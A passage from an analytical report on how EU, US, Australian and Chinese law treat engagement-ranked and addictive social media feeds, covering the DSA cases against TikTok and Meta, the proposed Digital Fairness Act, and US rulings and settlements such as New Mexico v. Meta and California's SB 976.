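This spares the Commission some difficult judgements about which preferences are good for people. If a ranked feed moves users' opinions to the right, as X's did, the Commission could ask whether the company had tested for such shifts and what it did with the results. It would still have to decide eventually whether a shift counted as a negative effect on civic discourse, a term the DSA doesn't define.

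### The cases against TikTok and Meta

So far, the Commission's main cases on feed design have concerned well-being rather than politics. In February 2026 it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the DSA, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. On 10 July it reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram (Moon, 2026, *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal*). The Commission argues that their features encourage addictive use, particularly among children and vulnerable adults, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*. It is also investigating Snapchat.

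On 6 November the European Commission made a separate preliminary finding about the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's For You feed. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told reporters that, as far as they knew, no regulator anywhere had taken such action against engagement-based recommendations before.

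A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's case, and the company can then examine the evidence and reply. TikTok disputes the November finding, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). None of these cases appears to have reached a final decision yet.

In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, Martin (2026) describes the investigation behind the November finding. Officials analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, and obtained internal documents from TikTok. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, because they argue such videos do harm through repetition. They concluded that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while, and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly.

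The Commission has kept its testing methods secret so that platforms can't adjust their feeds to pass. This is sensible, but it prevents outside researchers from checking the results. Independent audits support the claim about repetition. In one, automated accounts that watched political videos soon received mostly political videos. That audit couldn't show how repetition affects people's mental health because it didn't study human users.

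*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the 2025 edition of TikTok's own risk report. In the report, TikTok accepts that repeated viewing of "Concentrated Content" may reduce well-being even when each video is within the rules. Its main remedy is "dispersion", software that avoids recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes. A weakness of the report is that it doesn't specify how much repetition the software allows.

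TikTok rates the risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. It supports the lower rating with figures on videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok doesn't remove, as Isola points out, so those figures can't show whether dispersion works. A relevant measure would be how often users still get a fifth video on the same theme.

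TikTok may already have the data to show whether protections against repeated exposure work. Martin cites a Bloomberg report that the company withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. One member of the group was a 16-year-old American who took his own life in 2022 after the app showed him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. One death can't show whether the protections work, but if TikTok chose the group at random, comparing it with other users could show how much they reduced repetition, and perhaps whether they improved well-being. Having such a group also makes it harder for a company to argue that it couldn't assess the risk.

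The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want rather than on signals such as how long they watch. When researchers simulated a feed from Twitter users' stated preferences, it contained less angry content than the engagement-ranked one. But stated preferences wouldn't solve every problem. Someone with an eating disorder may ask for weight-loss videos, and honouring the request could lead them down the same rabbit hole.

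### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. It is a ban, so a company can't comply by assessing the risk or offering a setting. Breaking it can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To show that a feed breaks the main rule against manipulation, an authority would have to establish that:

- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
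- its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
- it leads them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken
- this causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Recommendation software that learns from data is an AI system under the Act, but an ordinary engagement-ranked feed would probably not meet all four conditions. Users know that software chooses the posts they see, and a model that predicts the next click is not obviously a "purposefully manipulative" technique. Recital 29, part of the Act's preamble, says that lawful and common commercial practices are not manipulative in themselves.

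The requirement of significant harm is another obstacle. The recital's examples are effects on health and finances, and it recognises that harm can build up over time, so months of lost sleep might qualify. The opinion changes in the X experiment probably wouldn't, because a new opinion about Ukraine isn't a decision and doesn't clearly damage anyone's health or finances. A new taste for celebrity gossip would be even harder to count as significant harm.

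Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. This rule still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but an authority doesn't have to identify a manipulative technique. Suppose a company finds in an A/B test that a new ranking formula doubles the number of weight-loss videos shown to teenagers with eating disorders, and keeps the formula because watch time has risen. Its records would show that it knew about the effect and benefited from it. The feed could well break the ban if the authority could also show that the extra videos were likely to make the teenagers ill.

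### When scrolling counts as a decision

The proposed Digital Fairness Act (DFA) would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which governs how businesses treat consumers online and offline. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the directive predates the attention economy. Under the directive's general test, which the DFA would keep, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken.

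Article 3(3) of the DFA would make clear that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision". The phrase suggests a purchase, which users of a free feed don't make. Suppose a man opens an app to watch one video, autoplay starts another, and he stays for an hour. His staying is a transactional decision, so an authority could ask whether an unfair practice caused it. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) say in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the provision clarifies how lawyers have come to interpret the present directive. It would still help authorities, who would no longer have to argue that continued use counts.

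They would still have to show what the average consumer would have done otherwise. Randomised experiments could provide that evidence. If people who can turn off autoplay leave after 20 minutes on average, and others stay for 30, autoplay probably accounts for some of the difference. Platforms run such tests all the time, but consumer authorities would usually have to demand the results.

An authority can also judge a practice by its effect on a vulnerable group. The DFA's definition of vulnerability covers disability, age, credulity and circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that circumstances can make someone vulnerable, but "of such gravity" sets a high bar. A recent bereavement might meet it, while ordinary tiredness at 2 a.m. probably wouldn't, even though being tired makes it harder to put the phone down.

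### The blacklist and the off switch

Article 10 of the DFA would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Its wording is close to that of Article 25 of the DSA, but it would apply to every business with an online interface. Authorities would not have to prove an effect on consumers in each case for the ten practices on a new blacklist. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, gives false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups as examples.

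Article 17, rather than the blacklist, covers addictive design. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI among the features Article 17 covers. A streak counts the consecutive days someone has used an app and resets to zero if they miss one. The AI interactions include chatbots that simulate a personal relationship to keep people talking. The Commission could add features later without a new law.

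Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025) reports that EU law had no definition of addictive design as recently as August 2025. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act (DFA) as the first EU legislative texts to use the term in their operative provisions. Stanciuc paraphrases the DFA's test as whether a company designed a feature to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have foreseen that it would, though other accounts add "excessive" use. A company therefore couldn't defend itself by saying that it only wanted to make its app convenient.

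The main duty is to give consumers accessible and effective controls for turning such features off. The features would remain legal for adults and could stay on by default.

It is less clear whether the duty would extend to engagement ranking. Unlike autoplay and endless scrolling, which make the next video easier to reach, ranking determines which video comes next. But a company can foresee that ranking by predicted watch time will lead some people to watch too much, so a ranked feed might meet the general test. In early 2025 the Commission was considering a right to opt out of algorithmic recommendations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts*. Users of very large platforms already have a similar option under Article 38 of the DSA.

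The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover in cases affecting consumers across much of the EU. National authorities would handle other cases. In joint cross-border cases, national law would have to set the maximum fine at 4% or more of turnover in the countries concerned. If a company earned €100 billion worldwide and €4 billion in those countries, the Commission could fine it up to €6 billion, while national law would have to allow a fine of €160 million.

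### The price of lost time

The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the proposals would prevent up to €13.7 billion of harm to consumers each year, including the value of lost time. The assessment thus treats lost time as a measurable consumer harm, as some researchers had proposed for the AI Act. According to a Chinese newspaper report, *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), the assessment also estimates that consumers would avoid €88.4 billion in financial losses between 2025 and 2035, and that businesses would spend €678 million a year on compliance.

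These figures allow a rough estimate of the part that comes from lost time. Spread evenly over ten years, €88.4 billion is about €8.8 billion a year, which leaves about €5 billion for time, or €11 for each of the EU's 450 million consumers. If an hour is worth €10, the proposals would save the average person a little over an hour a year, or about 11 seconds a day.

Some of those seconds would come from easier cancellations and other changes that have nothing to do with feeds. The 2020 experiment on American phone users led to an estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes of use a day. That is an estimate of the whole problem, while the figure in seconds is an estimate of what a law would prevent. Still, unless the assessment puts a very low value on an hour, the Commission must expect the off switches to recover only a tiny part of the time people would rather not spend.

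The estimate also can't show how much time users really lose, because someone who switches off autoplay and watches 20 minutes less may just miss videos she would have enjoyed.

### Off by default or on by default

Most of the criticism from consumer advocates is about whether users should have to turn these features off themselves. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn them off by default. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, reports that it rejected this partly to avoid disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Among respondents to the Commission's public consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted the features off unless people chose to turn them on. This is evidence that many of the people who care about the problem wanted a stronger remedy, though the respondents weren't a representative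 sample of Europeans.

At the launch, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen defended the Commission's choice by arguing that many adults like such features, for example streaks that help them exercise or learn a language (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*). Someone who wishes they were more motivated to study Spanish may be grateful for a streak. But this is a better argument for letting people turn streaks on than for having them on by default, and it lends little support to autoplay on a video app.

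Kim van Sparrentak, the Green group's negotiator on the DFA, fears another "stupid cookie banner" that makes users accept or reject a list of features whenever they open a site. The Commission has to decide how prominent to make the choice. A prominent one will annoy people, and many will click whatever makes it go away, but few people will find one in a settings menu.

Earlier experiments suggest that defaults matter a great deal. Before the X experiment, most participants had kept the default ranked feed, and people in the YouTube Shorts trial rarely revised their preferences unless software prompted them. Most people offered time limits in the 2020 phone experiment used them, but surveys had guided them through the settings.

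An off switch could therefore help many people if companies had to present it well. For example, a platform might ask each new user once whether to turn off all the listed features, with neither answer preselected. The DFA's blacklist would forbid repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, so a company that kept asking users to turn autoplay back on would be taking a serious risk. Article 29 would also ban interface designs that undermine compliance.

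Even a well-presented off switch might not work as its designers expect. One Chinese platform's reminders to go to bed increased late-night use, so a law that requires a remedy should also require companies to test it. Companies could first give the switch to a random group, measure use and satisfaction over several months, and publish the results.

Domínguez de Olazábal also warns that some features covered by Article 17 might be manipulative under Article 10, and that a company might argue that offering an off switch makes them lawful. She wants the final text to rule this out. Without such a clause, a duty meant to add protection could weaken existing protection.

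The DSA Observatory's academic paper *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposes banning design that systematically puts a company's commercial interests ahead of its users' autonomy. A ban would address the cause of the problem and spare users the work of protecting themselves. But almost every feed that carries advertising serves its owner's commercial interests, so courts would have to decide when this comes at the expense of users' autonomy, a concept philosophers disagree about.

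### Objections to the drafting

The lawyers who welcome the DFA also find faults in its text. Sibony and colleagues say its title is misleading, because the rules cover ordinary shops as well as digital services. They approve of the Commission's power to extend the digital blacklist, but think it should be able to extend the offline one too. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog argues that this power may go too far, because under the EU treaties only Parliament and the Council can decide the essential elements of a law, and a list of practices that are always illegal may be one of them. The blog also considers 12 months a short time to redesign interfaces across the whole consumer internet.

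The most important objection for feeds concerns the definition of addictive design. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction. ITIF (2026) also argues that a test based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use is meaningless, since books and television can be just as absorbing.

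The clinical objection is weaker than it looks. Consumer law doesn't usually require a medical diagnosis, and in the 2020 experiment people gave up money to restrict their own phone use, whether or not they had a disorder. But the criticism of "excessive" is fair, because the word has no meaning without a standard for how much use is enough. The DFA would be clearer if it named one, such as the user's own plans. *Addictive online design* (2026), from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds to the confusion by describing addictive design as aimed at holding attention and maximising engagement, which also describes ordinary entertainment such as thrillers.

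Before the Digital Fairness Act proposal appeared, Apple, Google, TikTok and other large companies told the Commission that existing EU law already addresses these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. They have a point about the biggest feeds, because the Commission has used the DSA against the same features on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. But TikTok is contesting a finding under that law, which weakens the argument. The argument is also weaker for games, shopping apps and other services that fall outside the DSA's rules for very large platforms.

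EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the small-business association SMEunited expects overlapping requirements to create legal uncertainty and compliance costs. A small shop with a website has little to do with addictive feeds, so Parliament could address part of this concern by narrowing Article 17 without weakening it for platforms.

### Stricter rules for children

The KIDS Act would ban addictive features for children, while the DFA would let adults switch them off. Regulators wouldn't need to show that a child had used an app compulsively, and parents wouldn't need to change any settings. But a company has to know which users are children before it can treat them differently. European Digital Rights objects that child-only rules lead to age checks in more places. It would rather see practices that harm people of all ages banned for adults too.

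The KIDS Act would also bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children, a rule that officials say the TikTok investigation inspired. This comes closer than anything in the DFA to regulating the value model, but its effect depends heavily on the word "solely". Platforms already mix engagement with other signals. On a literal reading, a company could comply by giving one survey-based prediction a tiny weight, and children's feeds would hardly change.

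Parliament and the Council could close this gap by limiting how much engagement may contribute to the score, or by requiring that a child's explicit request always override engagement. The second rule would be easier to check, because an inspector could set up an account as a 13-year-old, ask for no more videos about dieting, watch to the end any that still appeared, and count how many more arrived.

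## United States law and other approaches: product defects, free speech and opt-outs

The United States has no federal counterpart to the Digital Services Act. People who believe a feed has harmed a child mostly sue under older laws on negligence, nuisance and deception, and a few states have passed new laws on feeds for minors. Courts therefore have to decide whether a company can be liable for a ranked feed as a carmaker would be for a badly designed car, and whether the feed is speech that the government may not restrict.

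### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. If someone libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the writer but not Facebook. The First Amendment to the Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech and protects editors' choices about what to publish. For example, a state can't order a newspaper to print a politician's reply to an editorial.

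It is unclear how the First Amendment and Section 230 apply to ranking. If the order of a feed is the company's own expression, the First Amendment may protect it, but Section 230 may not, because it covers only other people's content. A federal appeals court took this view of Section 230 in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after the app recommended a "blackout challenge" video. If the order isn't expression, the First Amendment argument fails, but the company can still argue under Section 230 that the lawsuit blames it for passing on users' posts.

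Many plaintiffs try to avoid Section 230 by suing over an app's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), another appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that showed how fast users were travelling. The parents said the filter encouraged reckless driving, a claim that didn't depend on what anyone had posted. A ranked feed is harder to separate from users' posts, because its function is to select and order them.

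### Suing over the design

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for injuries from a defective product even if it took care. In 2023 the judge overseeing California's state-court cases against social media companies rejected such claims, but allowed claims of negligence, which require proof of carelessness. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, examined the apps feature by feature that year. She allowed product claims about weak parental controls and age checks, but held that Section 230 barred those about algorithms that promote addictive use.

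The main cases of 2026 were about the design of whole apps, with ranking as one part.

| Case | Claim | Finding | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Addictive design harmed her mental health | Jury found both companies liable, 25 March | $6 million | Both companies have appealed |
| New Mexico against Meta | Meta misled young users about risks and created a public nuisance | Jury found 75,000 violations, 24 March; judge found a nuisance, 6 August | $375 million in penalties and a $567 million fund | Meta said it would appeal |
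| State attorneys general against Meta, Oakland | Meta drove compulsive use, hid the risks and collected young children's data | None, because the parties settled on 26 August, eight days into the trial | Up to $17 billion over ten years | Settlement announced subject to court approval |

The Los Angeles plaintiff says she became addicted to the companies' platforms as a child. In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) and Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* report. YouTube appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

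Her case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what similar claims are worth. In *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, Stanciuc (2026) reports about 2,400 addiction suits in the federal litigation. At $6 million each, they would cost $14.4 billion, though some would fail and others would settle for less.

On 10 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let those suits continue without deciding whether Section 230 protects the companies. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* explains that the court considered Section 230 a possible defence to liability but not an immunity from being sued. Meta therefore couldn't appeal on that ground before trial.

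### New Mexico's order against Meta

The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) has detailed findings about ranking. The jury had already estimated that 75,000 people under 18 had used Meta's platforms without proper information about the risks, and it applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. An expert using Meta's data counted about 195,000 monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in the state, so the jury's figure equals about 38% of that number.

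Judge Bryan Biedscheid then decided without a jury whether Meta had created a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as clean air. Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory, arguing that a court could order the factory to stop polluting but could not close it. Biedscheid adopted the comparison, treating Facebook and Instagram as the factory, posts and advertisements as its products, and psychological harm to children and child sexual exploitation as its pollution.

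He found that Meta had designed features to maximise engagement and that these harmed teenagers. In 2022 Meta's own researchers classed 18.3% of weekly teenage Instagram users as showing behaviour associated with problematic use. A 2023 presentation stated that "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms". Narayanan, who testified as an expert, said Meta could ask users more often what they valued, rely less on implicit signals, and measure value over longer periods.

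Yet Biedscheid ordered no changes to how Meta's algorithms rank posts. He considered the state's proposals too vague to enforce, and he worried that restricting industry-wide features only on Meta's apps would unfairly damage the company. He also thought that an order controlling how posts appear would probably violate both Section 230 and the First Amendment. Earlier in the decision, he had held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from the lawsuit, because the claim was about the effects of Meta's design. On this reasoning, a company may have to pay for harm its ranking helped cause, even though a court can't order it to change that ranking.

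He ordered other measures for users under 18 in New Mexico:

- a limit of 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram
- no notifications overnight or during school hours, with some exceptions
- hidden like counts, unless a parent agrees to show them
- information screens for new users, on topics such as resetting the algorithm to escape a rabbit hole
- no recommending of their accounts to adults they aren't connected to.

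The last of these restricts a recommendation algorithm, but one that suggests people rather than posts. Meta employees reported in a 2019 internal document that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers.

The time limit averages three hours a day, so it mainly affects heavy users. The top 1% of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users spend at least 290 minutes a day on the site, or about 145 hours in a 30-day month.

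The $567 million is for reducing the harm, including $420 million for treatment. Biedscheid cut the state's proposed 15-year plan to five years, refused to make Meta pay for new clinics, and reduced the total because other companies share the blame. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that Meta has no deadline for introducing the changes.

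Calvert (2026), in *Lessons from New Mexico*, objects to states using nuisance law to make judges redesign services that carry speech. This objection to the order is weaker because Biedscheid did not change the ranking. It is stronger against the time limit, which restricts teenagers' access to lawful posts of every kind, including useful ones. Lubin (2026), in *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters*, welcomes the ruling as the first to find that a social media platform caused a public nuisance. Lubin was an expert witness in the case, and Biedscheid relied on his testimony.

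### The settlement with the states

The Oakland trial opened on 18 August with claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Meta said it faced theoretical penalties of $1.4 trillion. The proposed $17 billion settlement covers a much larger group of states, though not New Mexico. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, the settlement would cost Meta $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of that revenue. Meta denies the states' allegations, according to WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*.

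*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) sets out the main terms. Users under 18 would have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift either restriction. Meta would stop showing them like counts and offer them a feed that isn't personalised. An independent auditor would check that Meta complied. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) adds that the apps would interrupt continuous scrolling, including after 60 and 90 minutes.

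Some terms depend on Meta's competitors. If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube adopt comparable limits, the daily limit falls to one hour and the overnight block lengthens to nine hours. News From The States reports that Meta would otherwise pay only about 70% of the full amount. Meta has in effect agreed to pay about $5 billion more, out of a total of $17 billion, if its rivals accept similar restrictions, perhaps because it fears losing teenagers to them. The condition also makes sense for users. Students in the TikTok and Instagram experiments valued the apps partly because other students used them, so each teenager would miss less if the limit applied on every platform.

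JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains that the proposed settlement would be legally binding, so Meta couldn't simply reverse the changes as it could a company policy. Because the company agrees to the terms, a settlement also lets a state get restrictions that a judge might hesitate to impose. But nobody has to prove which features caused harm, and the settlement sets no precedent on whether a ranked feed can be defective.

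### Whether the science supports the verdicts

Expert witnesses in New Mexico disagreed about whether social media harms teenagers' mental health. Jean Twenge testified that most studies that follow adolescents over time find that social media use leads to depression. She also said that in experiments, people who quit or cut down on social media become less lonely and less depressed. Laurence Steinberg, Randy Auerbach and Michael Baiocchi, testifying for Meta, said that studies don't definitively establish that social media causes such harm. Biedscheid considered their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together.

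Zachary Ward, another witness for the state, estimated an attributable fraction, which is the share of cases that would not exist without social media:

attributable fraction = (R − R₀)/R,

where R is the actual rate of a problem and R₀ is the rate there would be without social media. He estimated that 21% of New Mexico's 11- to 17-year-olds with at least one mental health concern had it because of social media, equivalent to one in ten of all children that age. These figures imply that about 48% have a concern now and that about 38% would without social media.

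Nobody can observe R₀, because almost all teenagers live with social media. Ward estimated the effects of social media from published research and a 2023 survey of the state's students, adjusting for other causes the survey recorded. In that survey, high-school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less. Some of this gap may exist because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. If that explained half the gap, attributing all of it to social media would make the estimated effect about twice as large as it should be.

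The trend over time can support either side. Persistent sadness or hopelessness among New Mexico's high-school students was 16% higher in 2023 than in 2013. Even if social media caused the entire increase, that would account for only about 14% of cases in 2023, while Ward attributed 26% of depressive symptoms to it. But major depressive episodes more than doubled over roughly the same period, which would allow for a much larger effect. Many teenagers were already using social media in 2013, so the increase since then can't show social media's full effect.

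Researchers outside the courtroom are similarly divided. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of worsening mental health among young people. Candice Odgers, reviewing the book for *Nature*, replied that many researchers have looked for large effects and have mostly found none, or small and mixed ones. A committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in 2023 that research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

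A court can reach a verdict without settling this dispute. In a civil case, plaintiffs usually have to show only that their claim is more likely true than not, and under New Mexico law a cause of harm doesn't have to be the only one. The Los Angeles jury had to decide what happened to one person, who could have suffered serious harm even if the average effect on teenagers were close to zero.

The evidence about ranking in particular is weaker. Ward estimated the effects of social media as a whole, including messages from bullies and photographs of parties a teenager wasn't invited to. Among adults, leaving Facebook improved well-being slightly on average, but switching between ranked and chronological feeds on X had no significant effect on it. Biedscheid's findings include no comparable experiment on teenagers' feeds and rely on internal documents and expert opinion to connect engagement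 ranking with harm.

### Whether a personalised feed is speech

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back to lower courts, but a majority said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards. The majority did not decide how to treat feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that the First Amendment might apply differently to software that just shows people whatever it predicts they will like.

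California's SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, tests that open question. It bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without verifiable parental consent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). The term covers feeds personalised from a user's past behaviour. The law also sets a default limit of one hour a day, and from 2027 platforms must assess whether users are minors.

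On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block the main provisions. Google, Meta and TikTok had argued that personalising a feed is protected expression. Davila agreed that content moderation can be protected expression, because a company that removes posts about self-harm is making a value judgement. But he wrote that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A platform recommends cat videos because software predicts that the user will watch them, and nobody at the company has to make a value judgement about cats.

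A day later, Biedscheid concluded that ordering Meta to change its algorithms would probably violate the First Amendment. The two decisions show how differently judges can read *Moody*, but they don't formally conflict, because Davila was judging an industry-wide law that lets parents consent, while Biedscheid was considering detailed orders to one company.

Davila's cat example is partly persuasive, because rewarding replies more than likes doesn't express an opinion about any subject. But the First Amendment also protects an editor who puts a football result on the front page to sell newspapers. Davila could answer that the editor has read the story and judged it fit to print.

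Real feeds also don't simply mirror their users' interests. Companies choose the weights, limit repeated posts from one author and add predictions of quality. In the X experiment, Democrats saw a larger share of conservative posts in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which is hard to explain if ranking only reflects their interests. Few large feeds respond "solely" to users' behaviour, so if courts take that word literally, the exception in *Moody* may cover almost nothing. Davila avoided this difficulty by treating personalisation and moderation as separate activities, even when they contribute to the same feed.

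On 21 August he refused a second request to pause the law, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. In September the companies asked an appeals court to block it, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026). The Ninth Circuit had mostly upheld SB 976 in an earlier challenge by a trade association, but blocked its rule on hiding like counts. Biedscheid thought like counts were among the features least connected with content, so judges disagree even about which parts of an app count as speech.

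New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, similarly requires platforms to get parental consent before showing minors an addictive feed or sending them notifications about it between midnight and 6 a.m. The law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules, which she proposed in September 2025.

Both states define an addictive feed by its use of information about the user, whether or not anyone uses it compulsively. A list of the country's most-clicked posts would therefore not count as an addictive feed if a platform showed the same list to every teenager. A personalised feed trained on teenagers' survey answers about which posts were worth their time would probably need a parent's consent. These definitions are easier to enforce than the test of compulsive use in Europe's proposed Digital Fairness Act, but they don't distinguish ranking that serves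 users from ranking that exploits them.

### Opting out in Australia and China

Australia's 2026 proposal would let users opt out of algorithms without anyone having to prove addiction or illness, or decide what a good feed looks like. Australia already has a stricter rule for children, which since December 2025 has required large platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. An opt-out leaves the decision to the user, but many people never change a default, and most participants in the X experiment had not changed theirs.

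Some people who opt out will return. Larry Magid, an online-safety advocate who has advised Meta, told Sataua that he switched his Facebook feed to chronological order, found it boring and went back. He would prefer less aggressive recommendations that give more weight to the friends and interests people have actively chosen. He can't get that from an opt-out if the only alternative to the company's ranking is no ranking.

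China has required an opt-out since March 2022, under national rules on algorithmic recommendation. Companies must tell users that they use recommendation algorithms, and must publish the algorithms' basic principles. They must also offer either an option that doesn't target personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. Users must be able to choose or delete the tags that describe their interests. Deleting a tag is more precise than switching off all recommendations, because someone tired of celebrity gossip can remove that topic and keep her cookery videos.

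The Chinese rules also restrict the ranking itself, for adults as well as children. Companies may not use models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and they must promote "mainstream values". Companies whose services can influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the government. An American legislature could copy the rule on tags without much difficulty, but the First Amendment would forbid a rule telling companies which values to promote.

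### Changed preferences as a legal injury

American law on feeds mostly protects minors, mainly their health, sleep, safety and time. Biedscheid's order deals with depression, disordered eating, sexual exploitation and disruption in schools. SB 976 and New York's law treat compulsive use as the danger. None of them treats a change in taste or greater hostility between political parties as an injury in itself.

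A second New Mexico case against Meta comes closer to politics. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a different judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. The jury had counted 43,899,720 violations, which at $5,000 each would have come to about $219 billion. Because the violations were for deception, Meta could have shown people the same posts without breaking that law if it had described its platform accurately.

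An American law against polarising feeds would face a serious First Amendment challenge, because officials would have to judge posts by their effect on political opinion. Davila's reasoning would not help the law much. It is hard to blame a feed for changing users' interests if it only reflects them, and a feed that does change what people believe looks more like persuasion, which the First Amendment protects strongly.

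China has gone furthest towards treating the narrowing of users' interests as a harm. In November 2024 its internet regulator and three other agencies began a campaign against "information cocoons", a Chinese term close in meaning to "filter bubbles", and told platforms to stop pushing large amounts of very similar content. The same regulator enforces the duty to promote mainstream values, so it can also influence what users see instead.
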